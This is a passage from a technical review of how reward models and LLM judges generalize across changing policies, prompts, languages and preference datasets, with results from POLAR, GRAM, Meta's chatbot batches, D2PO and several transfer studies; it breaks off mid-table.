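One of their examples shows how much the reference affects the score. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as 3. A copy of that sentence scores 0.69. A correct answer that first spells out the word and counts the letters scores −6.48, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scores −9.52. The order is right, but the correct answer that shows its work scores about 7 points below the copy and only about 3 above the wrong answer. In another example, the task is to sum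 up the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A near-copy of the reference that replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scores −7.71, not far below an accurate and original joke at −6.92.

Fine-tuning InternLM3-8B-Instruct directly on the references left it at 56.44%, no better than before, so imitation alone doesn't explain the gains. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same human rankings as POLAR but without references or pre-training, brought it to 59.73%. Adding references raised this to 60.76%, and adding pre-training raised it to 63.18%. The ordinary reward model accounts for nearly half of the 6.7-point gain, and pre-training for about 2.4 points.

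Dou and colleagues acknowledge that references also cost money. Their early tests suggest that a reference written for a similar prompt may work, which would reduce the cost. But if a policy is already better than every available model, developers would have to get references elsewhere, such as from expert writers.

### Preferences from web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no preference labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. Their method, reward-based scaling, cuts passages of web text in two and trains a reward model to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons. A second term in the loss penalizes large positive or negative scores, which stops a few responses from getting extreme scores by accident.

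Harder comparisons produced much larger gains. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.8 points when the researchers cut passages only at sentence boundaries, and by 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in mid-sentence. They think this is because mid-sentence cuts kept more neighbouring passages in the same batch, so the wrong continuations were often about the same subject. The 7.7-point gain took only 11 million tokens of mathematical web text. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on mathematics and by 5.4 points on safety questions, which the text didn't cover.

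No policy wrote this training text for the reward model, so every policy is new to it, which makes this an unusually clean test of generality. Fan and colleagues trained two policies, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With the web-trained reward model, the smaller policy's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. With two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, it reached 41.9% and 43.9%.

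However, the researchers also ran a control with the same reward model before any reward training, when its output layer was still random. With this untrained model, the policy reached 39.9%, so learned preferences explain about 2 of the 15 points. The larger policy's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.7% with the trained reward model and to 42.8% with the untrained one. Without a control like this, an improvement in a policy's benchmark score is poor evidence that its reward model judges responses well. POLAR's experiments had no untrained control, although its lead over other reward models doesn't depend on one.

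Web text may be more useful for preparing a model to learn from preference labels than for replacing those labels. When Fan and colleagues then trained on ordinary preference data, a model that had first been trained on web text gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for the base model alone. An instruction-tuned version of the same model gained 13.1.

### Writing two answers before judging them

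*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also begins training without preference labels. The model first learns to generate two responses in a row to a given prompt, with the loss −log π(y₁, y₂ | x). In a second stage, it takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the label of the better one, A or B.

In the second stage, the target probability for the correct letter is 90% instead of 100%, a technique called label smoothing. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of 0.1 times the gap between the two scores. This loss is lowest when the gap is log 9, or about 2.2 points, so training doesn't reward widening the gap further.

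The GRAM paper compares several reward models trained on the same 400,000 preference pairs, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A scalar reward model was more accurate than a plain generative one on held-out pairs from the same dataset (69.3% to 66.8%), but less accurate on RewardBench, which was new to both (74.1% to 80.0%). GRAM was more accurate than either, with 70.4% on the held-out pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench.

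GRAM can also adapt to a task with few labels. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy on that task, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 available labels reached 77.8%. This suggests that developers could compromise by pre-training one general model and fine-tuning it for each use with a few thousand labels.

In another GRAM experiment, pre-training on data that matched the task's subject matter helped more than pre-training on broader data. The researchers pre-trained the model on 100,000 unlabelled pairs each time, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 labelled summary comparisons. Accuracy was 67.4% with general data that contained no summaries, 71.6% with general data that included some, and 74.7% with summaries alone. Broad data still helped, since accuracy without pre-training was 56.5%.

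Wang and colleagues trained only one new policy, Llama-3.1-8B. Its win rate on a standard chat test, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 4.56% to 12.63%, compared with 8.82% for the best alternative. Because this policy and the reward model share a lineage, the result is weak evidence about how well the reward model works with unfamiliar policies.

GRAM also needs a reference response, but during reinforcement learning the policy generates it by always choosing the most likely next token. This avoids POLAR's reliance on outside models but loses the common scale for comparing policies. The reward measures how much a response improves on the policy's usual answer, so a weak policy and a strong one can receive the same average reward.

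### Judges for many domains

A judge can also become more general by using more computation per response. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for judging, then a critique based on them, and then a score. Its developers sample several judgments and combine them by voting or with a second reward model. With repeated sampling, the 27-billion-parameter judge outperformed larger ones of up to 671 billion parameters. Because the judge writes its principles as it goes, developers don't have to foresee every criterion, but each reward requires generating several pieces of text.

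Training one judge on many subjects at once can make it less accurate. *RM-OPD* (2026) attributes this to interference between domains and to a sparse training signal. It instead trains a specialist judge for each of three domains, then merges them into one generalist. During merging, the generalist writes its own evaluations, and the specialist for the relevant domain gives feedback on every token. On chat questions, which were outside all three domains, training on the three domains together slightly lowered the starting model's accuracy, from 59.43% to 58.14%, while the merged judge reached 60.98%. The jointly trained judge did better on pairs of creative-writing responses, scoring 67.72% to the merged judge's 64.96%.

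## How far accuracy falls when the policy changes

Researchers can measure how well a reward model ranks responses from a changed policy by freezing the reward model, collecting new labels on pairs of the changed policy's responses, and counting how many pairs the reward model still ranks correctly. Few teams have published such counts, and the most detailed come from Meta's work on its character chatbots.

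### Four batches at Meta

Nie and colleagues collected preference data in batches and retrained their scalar reward model on all the data so far as new batches arrived. They tested four versions of the model, from September to December 2024, on four batches from the same months. The table gives pairwise accuracy on comparisons in which annotators read a finished conversation and judged alternative final responses.

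| Newest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell 15 points on the next batch, dated 25 days after its own, but did not fall further over the following ten weeks. The October and November models were also less accurate on the next batch than on their own, by 16 and 11 points.

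For other comparisons, annotators chatted with a character themselves and chose between two responses at each turn. The September model ranked 60.8% of these pairs correctly in its own batch, but 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% in the next three, which is no better than guessing. The December model scored between 63.1% and 66.9% on all four.

The sudden drop suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, which a reward model learned only by training on that batch. Policy drift alone would more likely produce a gradual decline, with the September model doing worse on December's responses than on October's. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

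The batches differed in more than the policy. Each drew on recent conversations, so the users, characters and topics changed too. Within the same series of releases, Meta added image generation in versions 9 and 10 of the chatbot. The annotators' questions also changed, although the team tried to keep its guidelines constant, and no batch was a clean sample of one policy's responses. The 15-point drop therefore reflects everything that was new in a batch, and the policy's share of it is unknown.

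In the length example used to argue about misspecification, a linear reward model trained on short and long answers together could rank neither. The bottom row of the table shows no such failure at Meta. The December model ranked responses from all four batches well, and it was slightly more accurate on the September batch than the September model had been. So the September model had the capacity to rank later responses and lacked only the data. This supports the advocates of general reward models on capacity, but the results also show that two or three earlier batches were a poor substitute for data from the next one.

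Noisy labels probably lower some of these scores. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the scalar model's accuracy from 66.8% to as much as 71.0%. When they tested against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, the best result was a rise from 59.0% to 60.2%. But this noise lowers every model's score on a batch, so it can't explain the gap between the September model's 57.2% on the October batch and the December model's 73.5%.

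The chatbot kept improving despite the reward model's low accuracy on the next batch. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised both engagement measures in live tests, with version 12 the exception. Other changes contributed to those gains, but a reward model that ranks 57% of pairs correctly still gives some useful guidance, and training averages its scores over many responses.

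### One reward model through a whole training run

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, followed a fixed reward model while a single policy trained against it. They used four toy tasks in which a formula gives the true reward, so they could check any pair of responses without annotators:

- Word Collector gives the policy a point for each of 30 common words that it fits into a 50-word response.
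- Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a response of 50 tokens.
- Contrastive Distillation rewards text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely.
- Math Expressions asks for the step-by-step working of an arithmetic problem and subtracts points for every edit needed to correct it.

The researchers trained the reward model on 50,000 pairs from the starting policy and then froze it. They trained the policy, a model with 125 million parameters (1.3 billion for arithmetic), by DPO on fresh pairs ranked by the reward model. At intervals, they took pairs from the current policy, discarded those with equal true rewards, and checked whether the reward model ranked the rest correctly.

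Accuracy fell in most of the tasks, and at some points it was about 50%. It fell most on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and held up better on Unique Nouns and Contrastive Distillation. The policy's final rewards partly match this pattern. With the frozen reward model, the policy reached 33.2 nouns per response on Unique Nouns but collected only 7.8 of the 30 words on Word Collector.

In a smaller test, Singhal and colleagues tested reward models trained on only 1,600 pairs on samples from the first sixteenth of a training run. Accuracy had already fallen to 60% on Word Collector, 48% on Unique Nouns and 43% on Contrastive Distillation. Fifty new labels raised it to 62%, 56% and 57%. Each test used 250 pairs, so a difference of two or three points means little, but here too, much of the drop came early in the run. The amount of data the reward model starts with also matters, since Unique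 Nouns was one of the tasks where the model trained on 50,000 pairs lost less accuracy.

The toy tasks may exaggerate the problem. Singhal and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on ordinary chat prompts, using a strong public reward model in place of annotators. Early in training, a reward model that they kept updating was more accurate than the frozen one, but by a smaller margin than in the toy tasks.

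### Harder pairs

The reward model's accuracy fell badly on Math Expressions, but this may not mean the model was failing. The policy still finished with an average score of −3.5, where 0 is perfect, compared with −17.1 for a policy trained by DPO on the original pairs alone. Each problem has only one correct working, so as the policy improves, more of its pairs consist of two perfect answers, which the researchers discarded as ties, or of two answers that differ by a digit or so. The remaining pairs may simply be harder to rank.

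This can happen in any task. Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's error in estimating that difference follows an independent bell curve with standard deviation e. Both curves are centred on zero. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s/e) / π

When the spread in quality among responses (s) is twice the size of the reward model's errors (e), the model ranks 85% of pairs correctly. If training makes the responses more alike, so that s falls to half of e, accuracy drops to 65%, and at a quarter of e it is 58%, even though the errors stay the same size. Noisy human labels lower accuracy further, because annotators' choices become more random as responses get closer in quality.

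Responses seem to grow more alike during training. In *EvoRS*, a study of training on writing and role-play, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that later responses receive a narrower range of scores when the scorer stays fixed. The responses may have become closer in quality, or the scorer may have stopped detecting the differences between them. Li and colleagues point to faults in the scorer. Its criteria may be too generic to capture the differences, or its scoring method may give different responses similar scores. Raychev and colleagues saw the similarity in the text itself. In their creative-writing experiments, 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line at the point where its gold rating was highest.

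To tell whether accuracy fell because of distribution shift or because the new pairs are harder, researchers can train a second reward model on the new responses and test both models on the same new pairs. If the pairs are just harder, the second model will also have low accuracy, so a clearly better result means the first model hadn't learned something that the new data contained. Meta's December model did far better than its September model on the later batches, and Singhal and colleagues' updated reward models stayed above chance on samples where the original models often failed. Harder pairs therefore can't explain the whole decline in either study.

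### Old and new judges on the same pairs

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did the most careful version of this comparison in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on responses from one group and tested them on responses from both.

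Each pair held one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the two could never become equally good. The older and newer test sets also used exactly the same questions, none of which had appeared in the judges' training. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for judges trained with DPO:

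| Judge | Responses judged | Untrained judge | Trained on older responses | Trained on newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | older | 30.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | newer | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | older | 33.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | newer | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | older | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | newer | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

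The judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by an average of 3.4 points. But the untrained judges, whose decline could not be due to outdated training, did worse by an average of 3.5 points. Without further comparisons, the entire decline could be explained by the newer pairs being harder.

The last column shows that outdated training data lowered accuracy. On the newer responses, judges trained on newer data beat those trained on older data by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. On the older responses, switching to newer training data changed accuracy by between +0.7 and −2.3 points. So the newer data helped specifically with newer responses and weren't better in general.

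The benefit depended on the training method. Newer data added 0.3 to 2.0 points on these problems with plain supervised fine-tuning, and 4.0 to 7.6 points when fine-tuning was combined with DPO. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Singh and colleagues tested two of the three judges and found gains of 1.3 to 4.4 points.

These losses are much smaller than Meta's, although the two studies measure accuracy differently. Singh and colleagues kept the questions fixed and used answers that are objectively right or wrong, while Meta's prompts kept changing and its annotators judged how engaging a response was. Singh and colleagues also compared separate models rather than stages of one training run. Reinforcement learning could reduce a judge's accuracy more, because it pushes the policy toward responses the judge overrates.

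### A frozen judge that held up

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured a frozen judge's accuracy during reinforcement learning and found little decline. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 26-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer. They had adjusted its probabilities on 1,024 answers from four other models and then frozen it. They also checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training against the answer key, but did not use those checks as rewards.

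Throughout the 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the score should have risen relative to that accuracy. Over the whole run, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. A more ordinary judge built on the same language model gave average scores 9 to 13 points below the true accuracy but ranked answers almost as well, at 94.3%. The first judge's special design therefore explains little of its ranking accuracy.

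This was a fairly gentle test, because the policy's accuracy on a held-out benchmark rose only from 72.2% to 76.8% and the judge was about 15 times the policy's size. The gap between average score and true accuracy could also stay flat while the judge got worse at ranking individual answers. The 95.6% figure includes easy comparisons between answers to different problems. When only one of eight answers to the same problem was correct, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, which is far above the 12.5% expected by chance but still often wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, and they ran the experiment once.

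Training the policy only on problems that it usually failed did make the judge overconfident. The judge's average score was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. But throughout that run, too, it accepted only 9% to 10% of wrong answers. The overconfidence came from the choice of problems, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. If the problems and the policy had changed together, as they did in Meta's batches, researchers could easily have attributed the overconfidence to the policy.

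### Why a fixed test set hides the loss

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set. This can't show whether accuracy falls on the policy's outputs during training, because a frozen reward model gets the same score on a fixed test set whatever the policy writes. The linear reward model in the length example would keep its near-perfect score on short answers throughout policy training.

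Adding newer data to the test set reveals only part of the drop in accuracy. When Nie and colleagues pooled all the finished-conversation data up to December, the September model scored 65.2% overall, but 72.5% on its own batch and about 57% on the three that followed.

A fixed test set can also favour the wrong reward model. Raychev and colleagues saved a judge at several stages of its training and tested each version on pairs of human-written stories. Accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 82.3% after 300 steps, but the version from step 250, which scored 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final version did, according to the gold judge. The final version may have been less accurate on stories written by the policies, but the researchers have no trustworthy figure for this because they couldn't reliably match their saved verdicts to individual stories.

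*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses experiments with a gold reward model to compare two ways of predicting which reward model will train the better policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Benchmark accuracy correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy, so choosing by it tended to favour the worse reward model.

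*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between several verifiers, and responses that score unusually high but have little independent support. These checks take less work than labelling and can show developers where to look, but measuring accuracy requires new labels on the policy's current responses. A small sample is enough to detect a loss as large as Meta's. With 200 labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a fall from 72% to 57% would be clear. To detect losses of about 4 points, like those of Singh and colleagues' larger judges, developers would need a margin of about 2 points, which takes roughly 2,400 pairs.

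## How preferences carry over to new prompts, languages and people

Developers also use reward models on prompts, languages and users that their annotators never covered. The prompt or the response may then be unfamiliar to the reward model, even if the policy stays the same. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. Then they machine-translated the source texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, keeping the human labels.

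| Source text | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| translated | translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the source text lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by more than 6. Some of the larger drop may come from the translation itself, since a clumsy translation can make it harder to tell a good summary from a slightly worse one.

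Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response that the model ranks higher, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap grew on translated summaries because the model's accuracy fell more than its confidence did.

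They also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. Light scrambling reduced accuracy faster than confidence, but with heavy scrambling confidence fell sharply too, and calibration was better than on the original English. If other reward models behave the same way, their confidence is most misleading on slightly unfamiliar responses, which a policy is likely to write early in training.

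Even when the source text was completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. A model that can rank summaries without the text they summarize must rely partly on how the summaries read, so it could give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong text.

### When the right answer depends on the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test that a reward model can do well on only by using the prompt. For each of its 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses to the same request, varying the formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. In an item about armed robbery, the new prompts include requests for a precise legal definition and for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

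The same four responses appear under all four prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the right response 25% of the time and rank 50% of pairs correctly. The best of 24 configurations, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to rank all four responses at once, picked the right one 49.27% of the time, about a third of the way from 25% to 100%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 picked the right one 49.16% of the time and had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%.

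Each prompt also had two paraphrases. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3 model did so only 16% of the time. Language models wrote all the responses and did most of the quality checks, although Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand, so some of the errors may come from items with more than one acceptable response.

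A reward model's scores can also depend on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used the same Skywork model to score identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The scores were systematically higher for the white or male version of the prompt.

### From English to other languages

*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language gives higher scores to better responses in another. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers need data in the target language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They started from two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters.

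On translated versions of RewardBench, the English-trained model had the higher average accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones. They made up for this on reasoning, where they were 26.7 and 16.9 points more accurate.

Hong and colleagues argue that training on English disturbs the multilingual model's internal representations least. A simpler possible explanation is that machine translation damaged the training pairs, especially those containing code or mathematics. The experiment compares English originals with translated copies, so it doesn't show that English data would work better than preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

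Transfer from English is also far from complete. The reward model ArmoRM-8B scored 90.4% on the English benchmark, 80.1% on the Spanish version and 69.6% on the Chinese one. GPT-4o, used as a judge, fell from 86.7% in English to 72.1% in Chinese. Newer models do better, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat earlier baselines on RewardBench translated into 23 languages. But ranking responses well within each language doesn't make scores comparable across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared evaluators on matching content in 23 languages and found that lower-resource languages received higher scores.

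*MENLO* (2025) tests whether responses sound natural to native speakers, which a translated benchmark can't show. It uses 6,423 human-annotated preference pairs in 47 language varieties. Prompted judges did worse than human annotators. Reinforcement learning improved the judges substantially, but they still differed from people.

### From one preference dataset to another

Datasets in the same language and on the same broad topic can also differ enough to cause trouble. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied this in a weak-to-strong experiment, in which a small model teaches a larger one. Such experiments imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. A teacher with 1 billion parameters learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from the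 teacher's labels. For comparison, the researchers trained another model of the student's size on original labels. These are the pairwise accuracies for the Llama models on three datasets about helpfulness:

| Training data | Source of labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | original | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | teacher | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
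| Anthropic Helpful | original | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | teacher | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | original | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback | teacher | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |

The student trained on HelpSteer3 was 75.7% accurate on HelpSteer3 but barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. The teacher's mistakes explain only part of this, since the model trained on original labels also fell to 61.0%. The researchers ran the same experiment on three datasets about harmlessness and with Qwen models. On average, a model trained on another dataset's original labels was 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the target dataset. Using the teacher's labels lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points, about the same as the 1.0-point drop within a single dataset. Most of the loss of accuracy across datasets would therefore have occurred without a weak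 teacher.

Le and colleagues reduced the extra loss from weak labels to 0.2 points by penalizing the student for changing its internal representations too much, but the 5.2-point loss from changing datasets remained.

The loss in accuracy can depend strongly on the direction of transfer. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on several datasets. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, the model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 74.4% correctly and the model trained on Arena data ranked 74.1%. On UltraFeedback pairs, the Arena model ranked only 66.2% correctly, compared with 77.7% for the UltraFeedback model. UltraFeedback is about 15 times the size of the Arena dataset and draws its prompts from many sources, so this result favours broad data. But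 even the UltraFeedback model ranked only 58.0% of pairs from Anthropic's conversations correctly, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on them.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

Transfer also depends on how a reward model computes its score. After DPO, developers can use the trained policy as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is the formula behind POLAR with the trained policy in place of the best one. This reward matches the policy as closely as possible, because the same network serves as both. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, which outputs a scalar score directly.

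Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on three datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the implicit models averaging 76.7% and the explicit models 76.6%. On other datasets, the implicit models averaged 63.5% and the explicit models 66.3%. The explicit models also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses.

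The difference affected training. Two more rounds with the explicit reward model raised a DPO policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers from 10.1% to 13.9%, while two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. Later, Zhou and Li found a similar gap between two versions of Tulu 3 8B. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of their pairs correctly, and the DPO policy ranked 55.4% correctly.

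Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison with six language models and got a more mixed result:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
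| RewardMATH | same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The researchers attribute the implicit reward's weakness on paraphrases to how the two rewards are computed. An explicit model scores its internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities token by token, so training that raises the score of one sentence may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. In a small test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. On paraphrases of these sentences, the explicit models were always right and the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

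An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, which contradicts another explanation, that it has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model recognized them with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a correct one.

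The implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code is less certain. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback and found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. They used only one 2-billion-parameter model for this comparison, and the two sets of test questions overlap only partly. Neither kind of model transferred from mathematics to chat and code, where models that had been 97% accurate did little better than chance.

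### Misjudgment and disagreement

A low score in a new setting can mean that the reward model misjudges unfamiliar responses, or that people there want something else.

As an example of misjudgment, suppose someone asks in Spanish at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. One response correctly says about 90 °C, and the other says 100 °C in smoother prose. A reward model trained on English scores the correct response 0.4 and the wrong one 1.2, which implies a 69% chance that a reader would prefer the wrong answer. Readers of both languages want the right temperature, so a reward model that handled physics or Spanish better would fix the problem for both.

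A reward model can transfer poorly because new users disagree with the original annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Suppose that 80% of the original annotators prefer the long response, but only 30% of the users in a new market do. A perfect model of the annotators scores the long response 1.39 points higher and agrees with 30% of the new users. The low agreement comes from the difference between the two groups rather than from an error in assessing the responses, so matching the annotators more exactly won't help.

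Refitting on the new users' choices would raise agreement with them to 70%. If the reward model serves equal numbers from both groups, 55% of its users prefer the long response, so no single ranking can match more than 55% of their choices. A model that knew each user's group could match 75%. A better general judge can correct the boiling point, but to judge the necklace it needs to know something about the user. *RMGAP* puts that information in the prompt, so low scores on it reflect misjudgment or faulty items rather than hidden differences in taste.

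Annotators often disagree, even within one pool. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, after setting aside ties and slight preferences. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Ordinary reward models gave the two responses almost as large a score gap when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. In one model trained on majority labels, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The researchers identified divisive pairs better by training a model to predict a range of ratings for each response.

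A reward model's accuracy can fall from one country to another even when most people in both countries want the same thing. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses survey data in which 78% of Argentines approved of the United States restoring relations with Cuba and 8% disapproved, compared with 54% and 24% of Mexicans. If people prefer responses that share their view, a model that always ranks approval first would match 91% of Argentines with an opinion but only 69% of Mexicans with one.

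*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than those of others, although the match depended more on the choice of reward model than on the group.

Comparisons between datasets usually don't separate a model's misjudgments from disagreement between annotators. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differed in prompts, responses and labelling rules. The preferred responses averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. One of their results suggests that the two datasets' annotators wanted different things. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.2% on HelpSteer3 and 58.4% on Anthropic's data. Another version, trained on labels that the small teacher chose with the help of principles written by the larger pretrained model, scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3 and 67.6%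 on Anthropic's data. Learning HelpSteer3's labels more closely seems to have made the model worse at predicting the choices of Anthropic's annotators, though a superficial habit such as favouring longer responses could have the same effect.

A reward model can be less accurate in a new setting because it ranks responses wrongly or because people there have different preferences. To find out which, developers can ask the original annotators and people from the new setting to label the same pairs. If the two groups agree but the reward model ranks the pairs differently, the model's ranking is wrong. If the groups disagree, no single ranking will suit both. Training a second reward model on the new labels, as Meta did with each batch, can't separate the two causes, because new labels improve accuracy in both cases.

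## Whether a matched reward model trains a better policy

Developers want an accurate reward model mainly because they expect it to train a better policy. To test whether a closer match helps, researchers need several reward models that differ only in how closely they match the policy, and they have to train a separate copy of the policy with each one. This is expensive, and few teams have done it.

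### One judge trained on three models' solutions

The closest controlled test comes from FAIR, Meta's AI lab. In March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues described training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. The judge read a problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning, and marked the solution right or wrong without a reference answer.

To train the judge, the researchers chose problems whose answers are equations, matrices or similar expressions, which simple software often fails to check. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the policy, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each one correct or incorrect. After balancing the two labels, they had 18,774 examples. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 when it didn't. This raised its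 accuracy on held-out solutions by about 10 points.

They trained two more judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model in the same way, but on solutions from other models. One learned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker than the policy at mathematics, and the other from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger. Each judge then trained its own copy of the policy on 3,000 problems. Another copy learned from the 32-billion-parameter model with only a prompt to guide it. These are the policies' scores on five sets of competition problems:

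| Source of the judge's training solutions | AIME24 | AIME25 | BRUMO25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy before training | 45.22 | 36.20 | 49.78 | 23.30 | 21.44 | 35.20 |
| none (prompted judge) | 54.38 | 43.53 | 53.76 | 26.70 | 31.02 | 41.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (weaker model) | 57.09 | 44.37 | 48.96 | 26.87 | 28.12 | 41.08 |
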